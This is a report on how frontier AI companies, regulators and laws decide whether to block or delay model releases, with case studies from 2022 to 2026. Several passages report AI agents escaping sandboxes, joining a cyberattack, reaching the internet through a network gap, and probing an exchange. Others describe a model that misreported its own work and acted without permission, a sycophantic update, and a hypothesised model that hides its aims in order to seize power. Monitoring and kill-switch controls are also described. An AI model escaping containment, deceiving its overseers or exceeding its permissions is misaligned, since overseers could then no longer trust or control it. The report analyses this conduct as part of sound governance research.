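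OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, appoints the group and makes the final decision. The group can advise but cannot delay a release, so the chief executive could ignore its advice to wait without needing an override.

The board's Safety and Security Committee has much more power. In September 2024 OpenAI committed to briefing it on safety tests for major releases. When OpenAI reorganised its business in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general negotiated terms that let the committee demand more safeguards for a release or halt it, even one that the Preparedness Framework would allow. The committee belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls the company. Its chair at the time of the agreement, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, had no seat on the company's own board.

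The committee can formally block a release, but OpenAI can release a model if the committee does nothing. Apart from Kolter, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the agreement was made, so the people who could halt a release also had duties to the company seeking it.

OpenAI has since added checks at earlier stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. For its Astra models, OpenAI also introduced a compulsory alignment evaluation before wider use by staff, which tests whether the model behaves as its developers intend. The company says it has given employees clearer rules on when to escalate a concern. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the Preparedness Framework under the company's policy on raising concerns, and OpenAI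 promises to investigate.

The thresholds that the Safety Advisory Group applies may soon change. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. But according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company said in August that the original framework, mostly written in 2023, was obsolete for models that can hack on their own. The framework's 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must first publicly acknowledge the change and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase overall risk.

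### Anthropic's scaling officer and its Trust

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, the company's own experts assess the risks of its models and draft a Risk Report. Other employees, and usually some trusted outsiders, look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any release that depends on it should go ahead.

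The Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee who makes sure that the company carries out the policy. The officer also approves releases, settles what the policy means in doubtful cases and receives reports of breaches, so an officer acting as the checker would be checking their own decisions. If a release needs the signatures of both the officer and the chief executive, the officer can block it by refusing to sign. But the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them, and no rule that stops the chief executive from replacing an officer who disagrees.

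Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, normally learn of the decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. They must approve the Risk Report only when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. Requiring a second opinion here makes sense because a company under competitive pressure will find the argument attractive. But the policy does not specify who decides whether the argument played a major role.

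The Trust gained some powers in April 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). It can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, it must approve the reviewers, and the company must brief it regularly. None of these powers would delay an ordinary release.

The outside reviewers are also unlikely to delay a release. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each new model. The board sees the report only after the executives have approved it. Reviewers receive it within a week of the board and the Trust and have 30 days to comment, so their comments may arrive up to 37 days after the board sees it. Anthropic hopes to have the outside review take place before the board's, but does not yet require this.

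A full outside review is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it crosses a threshold for automating AI research, roughly the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a share prospectus that it had met this threshold, a day after writing that its newest released model probably did not. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company based the prospectus claim on its expectations of future models. Both statements can be true, but they leave it unclear whether the next report must go to an outside reviewer.

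The rules on reporting breaches are more precise. Employees can report a suspected breach anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not answer to that officer. If the report is about the officer, one of the recipients must be a director. The board receives a quarterly summary of all reports, including unfounded ones, and must be told promptly of any confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk. The policy forbids retaliation, and Anthropic promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. A checker who loses an argument with the officer can therefore take it further, which the representatives at Boeing had no simple way to do, but the release can go ahead in the meantime.

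GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of ability. The current policy promises a delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors with a highly capable model, or if all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. Anthropic can still choose to pause at other times, but employees who want a pause can no longer point to a general promise.

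### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lets a committee block a model's general release. Under the September 2025 version, if a model reaches a "critical capability level", its developers must write a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptable. Google can make the model generally available only after the "appropriate corporate governance body" finds the case adequate. But the committee is part of the company's management, and the framework does not specify who sits on it or whether a more senior executive can overrule it.

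Microsoft's and Meta's frameworks, both from February 2025, leave release decisions to senior executives. Microsoft's framework is also subject to internal audit, which Schuett recommends for all developers of advanced AI.

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, relied more on numbers in its August 2025 framework. It would release a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 of a set of restricted questions, on subjects such as biological weapons, and lied less than half the time on a test of honesty. Limits like these are easy to check but not necessarily strict, since a model could lie in 49% of the test cases and still pass.

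In all six companies, employees run most of the tests. The table uses the framework versions described above.

| Company | Who reviews the results? | Who decides? | What is the board's part? | How can staff report a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Its safety committee can halt a release | Through the policy on raising concerns |
| Anthropic | Other employees, usually with some outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Hears afterwards; must approve in one situation | Anonymously, to a choice of recipients |
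| Google DeepMind | A corporate governance body | The same body | Not described | Not described |
| Microsoft | AI governance staff | Executive officers or their delegates | General oversight | Through existing company channels, anonymously if they wish |
| Meta | A central review process | Senior executives | Not described | Not described |
| SpaceXAI | Employees responsible for particular risks | Not described | Not described | Anonymously, to the company |

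Under these frameworks, only senior executives, committees of managers and, at OpenAI, a committee of directors can block a release. An ordinary safety employee who finds a problem has to persuade one of them.

### Sorting Anthropic's conditions

More employees could help enforce the conditions for a release if more of those conditions were observable. Anthropic's policy is detailed enough to sort its conditions by whether they are observable, although some apply to the regular Risk Reports and not to each release.

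| Observable items | Judgement items |
|---|---|
| Has the company published a Risk Report in the last six months? | Is the new model "significantly more capable" than those already analysed? |
| Does the report include test results for every model it has to cover? | Did the testers try hard enough to bring out dangerous abilities? |
| Did the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer both approve the report? | Does a model cross the threshold for automating AI research? |
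| Did the board and the Trust receive the report and the internal criticism of it? | Did marginal risk analysis play a "major role" in the decision? |
| Did at least 200 employees receive the complete report? | Does the public version leave out something important? |
| Does the public version disclose each redaction? | Are the safeguards as strong as before? |
| Are the outside reviewers free of any financial interest in Anthropic? | Do the benefits justify the remaining risk? |

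A junior employee with access to the records could check everything in the left-hand column, and nobody could reasonably dispute the result. About once a year, Anthropic pays an outside firm to do a similar check, which covers whether the company followed its main procedures but not whether its decisions were good.

The judgement items often determine which observable items apply. It is easy to see whether the board approved a report, but the board has to approve it only if marginal risk analysis played a major role. An outside review is just as easy to confirm, but it is required only if someone concludes that a model has crossed the threshold and that the public report omits something important. An executive could therefore avoid both steps without breaking a rule, by deciding, perhaps sincerely, that the conditions for them had not been met.

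The left-hand column omits an obvious item, whether the tests covered the final version. The policy requires test results for each model in the report but does not specify how similar the tested version must be to the one on sale.

Anthropic has moved towards judgement items over time. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began requiring a reasoned case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It argued that fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early. In 2026 it also stopped defining future safeguards as a list of controls, which it had found too rigid. These are reasonable objections to a checklist in a field that changes every few months. The hospital's five precautions worked as a list partly because the right way to insert a central line did not change from year to year.

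When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had completed one round of tests three days late. It could measure the lapse exactly because the policy set a deadline. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed testing. By February 2026, the company wrote that ruling out one of its thresholds required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A checker cannot identify a lapse in a subjective assessment as exactly as a missed deadline.

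### Releases to the company's own staff

A developer's employees usually start using a model before the public does, and the decision to give them access attracts less attention than the public release. No customer or journalist sees the model, and there may be no launch date at which to hold a review. But staff may give the model access to valuable systems and let it work on the next generation of models. Anthropic warns in its policy that such a model could tamper with how its successors are trained, or with the evidence about whether they are safe.

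Company rules now cover internal use to some extent. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework extends safety cases to some large-scale internal uses. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the company's review before internal deployment. It also includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude, which is not an independent checker because it is Anthropic's own AI model. If Anthropic determines that a model its staff use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, so employees may use the model for weeks before outsiders can read about the danger.

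Some proposals go further. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. This check would come before the company had a finished model to sell, when a delay costs less and fewer people are waiting. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic suggests that companies with highly capable models restrict what even their chief executives can do with them.

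Both companies have also begun to let outside evaluators work inside them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that will examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement includes procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing the findings, as well as cooling-off periods, which should discourage assessors from going easy on a company in the hope of a job there. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants the law to require embedded evaluators with access like that of employees. Anthropic has started to work with such evaluators voluntarily.

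Embedded evaluators would notice more than outsiders who read a report, and they have less to fear from the chief executive than employees do. In the earlier probability model, embedding evaluators should therefore raise d (the chance of noticing a problem) and s (the chance of objecting to it). It raises u (the chance that the objection succeeds) less, because the company still makes the decision.

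### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, turns some of these promises into legal duties. It requires large developers of advanced AI to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. By the time it launches a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and the extent of outsiders' involvement. It must send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.

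No official has to approve a release, and the developer writes its own framework. It can weaken the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A checker inside the company can now argue that breaking the framework is illegal, which is a better argument than saying it is unwise. But the attorney general can seek at most $1 million for each violation. In the earlier hypothetical example, a month's delay cost the developer $50 million, so a company that considered only the fine would launch on time and pay it.

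The law is easiest to enforce where it requires a document. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI may have broken SB 53 with its latest releases. The group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outsiders can make this kind of accusation because they can check whether a document has been published. It would be much harder for them to argue that a published assessment reached the wrong conclusion.

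New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have been a judgement item with legal force, which a safety employee could have cited against a launch. The governor negotiated amendments that removed it and brought the law close to California's. Developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

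### Europe's rules

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to giving an outsider the power to block a release. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models and order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before launch, so in practice it is more likely to remove a model from the European market than to keep it off. Removal comes too late if people have already downloaded the weights.

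Developers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, though the Act still applies to it.

Under the safety chapter, a developer must define in advance the level of risk it will accept, and go ahead only if its model's risks are acceptable. It must normally give the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time of launch. It must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. Under the code, companies should divide responsibility for risk among different people, including someone who gives the board assurance that the arrangements work. This resembles the three lines of defence.

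The company still decides which risks are acceptable, but it has to explain the decision to a regulator that can reject it. This gives a safety employee more influence, because a launch that ignored a documented objection would look bad if the Commission later asked for the records. Companies' risk assessments still have gaps. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, hacking and loss of control before release, but is in the early stages of assessing harmful manipulation.

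### Whistleblower protection

A whistleblower law mainly reduces c, what a person loses by objecting. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of a serious safety incident. They may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

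Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company has to send monthly updates to the person who made a report and inform its directors and officers every quarter. A quarterly summary is too slow for a launch next week, so the employee would do better to approach a director or the attorney general immediately.

This protection covers the people most likely to be checkers, but not everyone who might notice a problem. A marketing employee who discovers that the company skipped a test would have to rely on California's general law, which protects employees who report suspected violations of any statute or regulation. The European Union's AI Act extended the general whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act from August 2026.

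American securities law may also help at companies that sell shares to the public. It protects employees who report that a company has misled investors, and in large cases the regulator can pay them 10% to 30% of the money it collects. Anthropic has described a safety threshold in a prospectus, so an employee who knew the statement was false might have a securities complaint as well as a safety complaint. Any award would probably arrive years later, as Cheryl Eckard's did.

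All these laws protect someone who reports a problem, but none gives that person the right to stop a release. Retaliation can also be hard to prove. Boeing's checkers worried about their pay and assignments, and a court will recognise a dismissal as retaliation more easily than a low bonus.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Microsoft did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. The company sets up controls to monitor its models during training and release, and an internal team checks that the controls work. An external auditor or evaluator assesses them independently. An independent committee of the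 board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police.

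In early December the companies agreed to dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
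| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The last commitment is weaker than the others because the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by that date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The board committee is also the layer best placed to halt a release over the chief executive's objection.

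If all six companies carry out the accord, each will have an internal checker, an outside checker and a group of directors who hear from both. That is more than the frameworks of Google, Meta and SpaceXAI describe, and it largely matches Schuett's proposal for a route to the board that does not depend on management. The accord does not require any company to let either checker delay a release.

Companies can also easily meet the first deadlines without changing much. Anyone can check whether a company has named a team and signed a contract with an auditor by December 31. But each company chooses its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the usual system, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every dated commitment and still release several models before its auditor reports on any of them.

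## Cases of AI releases delayed, withheld or pushed through

A framework gives some people the power to block a release, but it can't show what happens when they, or anyone else, object to one. The evidence about such objections comes from company statements and newspaper reports, most of them about OpenAI. The important facts in each case are whether a written rule required some step, whether anyone skipped the step or overruled a colleague's judgement, who noticed, whether that person could stop the release, and what happened next.

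### GPT-4 in India

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) explains that the companies had agreed on levels of ability that triggered a review before a model's first release or its later use in a product.

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the joint board's approval. The public learned of this in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that spring, described it to The New York Times. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz later reported in The New Yorker that the users did not know they were trying GPT-4 and that OpenAI had advised against the test (summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing,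 report claims*).

Anyone could have checked whether the joint board had approved the test, even without technical skill. But the check was weak because Microsoft ran Bing on its own computers and could start the test without the board's signature, whereas a drug manufacturer cannot legally release a batch without its quality unit's approval.

Microsoft released a chatbot based on GPT-4 to Bing users in many countries in February 2023. Later that year, in its response to the British government, it cited GPT-4 as an example of a model that had gone through the joint review. That may be accurate for the main launch, but a reader would not have guessed that Microsoft had already tried the model on the public without approval.

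OpenAI's own directors were also poorly informed. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, chief executive Sam Altman did not tell them about the Indian test. In the winter of 2022 he told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that the joint board had approved only one.

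This account comes from one side of a bitter dispute. Toner and three other directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. But the directors could have settled the matter quickly if the joint board had sent them its decisions in writing. Instead, they relied on the chief executive, who wanted the release.

### Nine days to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. Fortune (2024), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that staff had only nine days to test its safety. A Washington Post report, republished by the Sun Journal, put the time at about a week and quoted unnamed employees who complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Speaking on the record, a company spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

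OpenAI's submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* is more reassuring. It says that more than 100 outside testers, from 29 countries and speaking 45 languages, had access to GPT-4o for several months before launch. Both accounts can be true, because the outsiders tested versions from different stages of training, while the rushed tests were OpenAI's own checks for severe risks close to launch. A release checklist that required only several months of outside testing would not have caught the rushed internal tests.

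Nobody seems to have skipped a required step. OpenAI's published framework set no minimum time for testing, so employees who wanted longer could cite only their own judgement in objecting to a launch date. If a rule had required, say, three weeks between the final version and the launch, any employee could have seen a breach and pointed it out.

The testing team did arrange a fallback. One member told the Post that he had seen in April how tight the schedule would be, and that company leaders had agreed to launch an earlier version, which the team had already examined, if the tests found something alarming. This should have raised the chance that management would uphold an objection (u in the earlier model), because it could do so without cancelling the event. OpenAI did not use the fallback after the tests, so nobody knows whether management would have kept its promise. The same team member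 told the Post that top executives fully supported the team, which suggests he thought it would.

### The update that felt "slightly off"

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users excessively, praise bad ideas, and encourage people's anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and in May it published a frank account of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

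The update had passed OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial comparing it with the old version seemed to like it. Some of the experts who talked to each new version before launch said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the formal tests measured flattery. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the experts' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

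This is the clearest public case of a company overruling a judgement about a release. The testers noticed the problem in time and told the decision-makers, but they had no power to stop the launch and no written criterion to cite. A checklist would not have helped them, because every item would have been ticked. OpenAI's favourable test results may even have given it false confidence, as incomplete lists seem to have done for the medical students in Kämmer and colleagues' experiment.

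The company promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before every launch, and to treat deception, unreliability, made-up facts and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It also said it would block launches because of testers' impressions even when the comparison with users looked good, and would let some users volunteer to try new versions early. These changes give more weight to a checklist item that still depends on judgement rather than on something a checker can observe. Someone senior still has to decide, with a launch waiting, whether "slightly off" is bad enough to block it.

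The mistake was cheap to correct, because OpenAI ran the model on its own computers and could restore the old version within days.

### Late tests and missing reports

Developers rarely report breaking their own frameworks, and the breaches they do report are mostly small. The most detailed report is Anthropic's 2024 review of its first year under its scaling policy. Besides the round of tests that it finished three days late, the company found that it had not made clear how and where staff should record changes to its provisional tests. It also found that testers might have got slightly better performance from the models with standard techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic judged that these lapses created minimal risk at most.

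The weak testing techniques could have mattered most, but outsiders would have had great difficulty noticing them.

Outsiders have mainly caught developers releasing models without documentation. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, calling that version experimental, and published its model card, a summary of the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. Security researchers complained when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in April 2025. OpenAI's framework, quoted by CyberScoop, concentrates on releases with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" that an existing report does not already cover. OpenAI decided that GPT-4.1 was not such a model, so on its own reading it had not skipped a step.

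In both disputes, everyone agreed that the document was missing but disagreed about whether the rule applied yet. An executive who wants to launch on time can avoid a paperwork delay by calling the model experimental or a minor advance, and may well believe it.

### Claude Mythos and the case against delay

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos, generally available. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the company offered it, through Project Glasswing, only to selected organisations that would use it to repair their own systems. Anthropic wrote in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this decision. No checker had to enforce a rule, and Anthropic has not described any disagreement about the decision. The case shows that a developer can hold back a valuable product when its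 leaders want to, but very little about what happens when they do not.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on a blog of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that the delay may have done harm. Anthropic's staff had been using the first version since February 24, about six weeks before the announcement. The public still could not use it when the essay appeared, about four months after staff started using it.

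The argument starts from companies' use of AI to build more AI. If a developer's staff let a model with bad aims do research on its successors, it may pass those aims on, and its successor may be able to seize power once the company releases it. On this view, a safety test just before the public launch would come too late, because a very capable model could hide its aims during the test and the company would be under heavy pressure to release something so useful. The author is equally worried about a model loyal to a handful of people inside the company.

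Delaying only the public launch also widens the gap between what the company can use and what everyone else knows about. Outside researchers cannot study the model, officials do not see how fast AI is progressing, and a few people control the most powerful systems. The author thinks a limited release such as Glasswing misses most of the benefits of a public one, and recommends that developers delay a public launch only if they also slow development and internal use. The author would prefer that companies publicly release models that can automate AI research before using them for that research.

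The essay lists several objections, some of them strong. A public release lets criminals use the model too, and the author concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. Competitors can also use the model for their own research or train cheaper models on its answers, which may be the most serious drawback of release. And a company that learns to delay launches may find it easier to delay internal use later. The author calls the conclusion tentative and the post less polished than usual.

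The essay's weakest part is its claim that Mythos was not dangerous enough to justify the delay, which it gives little support. But events later in 2026 strengthened its more general point. The worst incidents OpenAI reported that summer involved models it was still training or testing, so a checker who could stop only a public launch would have been too late to prevent any of them.

### Two pauses in training

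On July 20, 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that it had suspended its own staff's access to a model built for long tasks. The model had failed in new ways during limited internal use, and OpenAI used the failures to write new tests. As with the flattering version of GPT-4o, staff had carried out the required tests before deployment, but those tests did not cover the danger.

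The same day, OpenAI discovered that thousands of its AI agents had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment, and that hundreds had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI shut the agents down and stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers until it had checked each kind of work. From late July, it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the August statement that announced this pause, added that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

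The statement describes these as the company's decisions and does not identify who called for them, so it's unclear whether safety staff stopped the work or executives did. It is more specific about future stops:

1. Automated monitors look for signs of unauthorised access, theft of data, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat the safeguards.
2. The system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting such activity.
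3. For the most serious alerts, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. If those teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

Under the last step, the work stops unless somebody can show that the alarm is mistaken. This puts the burden of proof in the right place, which NASA failed to do before the shuttle accidents. The step also turns part of a difficult judgement into something anyone can check, namely whether half an hour has passed. But the research team may want its own training run to continue, and the statement does not explain what happens if the three teams disagree. The monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, about a fifth as much as the work it monitors.

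The new controls failed within five weeks. On September 20, an agent that OpenAI was training to search only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. In an incident report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. A reviewer who checked only that the safety case existed and that someone had approved it would have missed the false assumption.

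OpenAI first stopped the affected run and later extended the pause to other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) gives the dates the company later provided for the pause, September 20 to October 1, and reports that monitors had detected the agent. The wider pause probably began a few days after September 20, because OpenAI announced it on September 25. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided on the wider pause within hours of another disclosure about its agents.

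The company set two conditions for starting again. In its incident report, it required staff to confirm that they had closed the gap and to make further attempts to break the system. In its public statement, it promised to resume only when it was "confident" in additional safeguards. A checker could enforce most of the first condition, but almost nobody could enforce the second.

Carrying out a decision to stop requires a working shutdown mechanism. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed in the September incident. By November, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI had a system that could cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The system also cuts off output if it goes down itself, and automatically pauses the work if a model reaches the internet.

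Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the research organisation Transluce, rather than OpenAI, found signs that an OpenAI agent had tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. Outside checkers may therefore find problems that a company misses even when it monitors its own models closely. In November California sued OpenAI over at least 80 escapes from test environments and asked a court to order better safeguards.

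### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, during the second pause, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks without help, but *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it had become worse in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

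Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said publicly that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". That was a judgement, although the tests behind it produced scores that OpenAI could compare with the previous model's. After the GPT-4o episode, the company had also promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. OpenAI has not published the scores or the standard, so outsiders can't tell whether the model missed a fixed standard or managers set one after seeing the results.

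Reports differ over whether the decision was permanent. Zeff writes that OpenAI scrapped the release and would concentrate on safer future models, while *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) calls it a delay. Customers could use a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November, so OpenAI probably lost several weeks of sales from a better model rather than a whole generation of its technology.

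This is the best public example of safety staff objecting to a particular release and getting their way. However, their request suited their employer unusually well. Altman had already called for the industry to slow down, the company had just admitted another escape, and its president was due at the White House the next day to discuss AI safety. It is not known whether the staff could have stopped the launch if Altman had wanted to go ahead.

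Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several other safety staff who had recently left OpenAI, including Jain's predecessor, Johannes Heidecke, and the company's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar. It does not connect any of these departures with a dispute over a release. The article also quotes Toner, by then a former director, who welcomed the first pause and argued that what matters is whether developers give themselves enough time to meet a reasonable standard, by choice or because they have to.

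### What stays out of the record

The public usually sees little evidence of a successful stop. If a safety employee persuades a manager to postpone an unannounced launch, customers never learn that it was planned. In its November account, OpenAI mentions that it had held back "models, including GPT-6.1 Astra", when it needed more time, so it apparently held back at least one other model.

An override that does no visible harm stays hidden too. The public learned of the Indian test only because a former employee spoke about it roughly a year and a half later, and Microsoft denied it at first. Employees who lose an argument may stay quiet because they are bound by confidentiality, hope for a promotion, or decide when nothing goes wrong that they had worried too much.

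A made-up example shows how badly this can distort the record. Suppose safety staff across the industry object to 200 releases, and managers uphold 100 of the objections and override the other 100. Five of the upheld objections become public. Ten of the overrides cause visible harm, and all ten become public, along with five of the 90 harmless ones. Newspaper readers would know of 15 overrides and five upheld objections, and would conclude that managers override three in four objections. They would also think that two-thirds of overrides cause harm, when only a tenth do.

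Companies can also bias the record the other way by publicising their own restraint. Anthropic's announcement about Mythos was a warning, but it also advertised a very capable model. OpenAI had good reason in September 2026 to show politicians that it could stop. The large number of stops announced in 2026 may therefore reflect both more stops and a greater wish to publicise them.

OpenAI has since made disclosure a little less dependent on its executives. EconoTimes reports that employees can propose that the company disclose a safety incident, and that disagreements go to the Safety Advisory Group. The chief executive appoints that group, so he could still influence which incidents the company discloses.

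### Skipped steps and overruled judgements

| Case | Was a written step skipped? | Was a judgement overruled? | Who noticed? | Could they stop it? | What followed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Yes, the joint board's approval | Reportedly, OpenAI's advice | People at OpenAI | Not in practice | The test went ahead |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | No, but staff rushed the tests | Yes, by some employees' account | Employees | No | Launch on schedule |
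| Anthropic's tests, reported in 2024 | Yes, one round was late | None reported | Anthropic's own review | Unknown | A longer interval between tests |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Model card came late | None reported | Outsiders | No | Google published the card |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | Disputed | None reported inside OpenAI | Outsiders | No | OpenAI defended its decision |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | No | Yes, the expert testers' | The testers | No | Withdrawal and new launch rules |
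| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | No | None reported | Anthropic | Yes | Selected users only |
| OpenAI's long-task model, July 2026 | No, the tests missed the failures | None reported | OpenAI | Yes | Suspended access, new tests |
| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | None reported | None reported | OpenAI | Yes, but after the attack | Two-week pause |
| OpenAI's search agent, September 2026 | None reported | None reported | Automated monitors | Yes, but after the escape | Pause until October 1 |
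| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No | No, management agreed | Researchers | Unknown | No release |

The table contains three skipped or late steps (India, Anthropic's tests and the Gemini card) and two overruled judgements (both versions of GPT-4o). GPT-4.1 belongs to neither group because people disputed whether the rule applied.

Small changes in how the cases are counted would reverse the result. The Indian test could count on both sides if OpenAI did advise against it, and a stricter reader might leave out the Gemini card because Google had labelled the model experimental. The cases also differ too much in importance to add up sensibly, since a three-day delay in a round of tests is hardly comparable to trying an unapproved model on the public.

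Even if the five cases were a random sample of all such failures, two overruled judgements out of five would give a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 85% for the true share. The sample is far from random, because outsiders can spot a missing document themselves but usually hear about an overruled judgement only if the company or an employee tells them. Overruled judgements are therefore probably more common than the count suggests.
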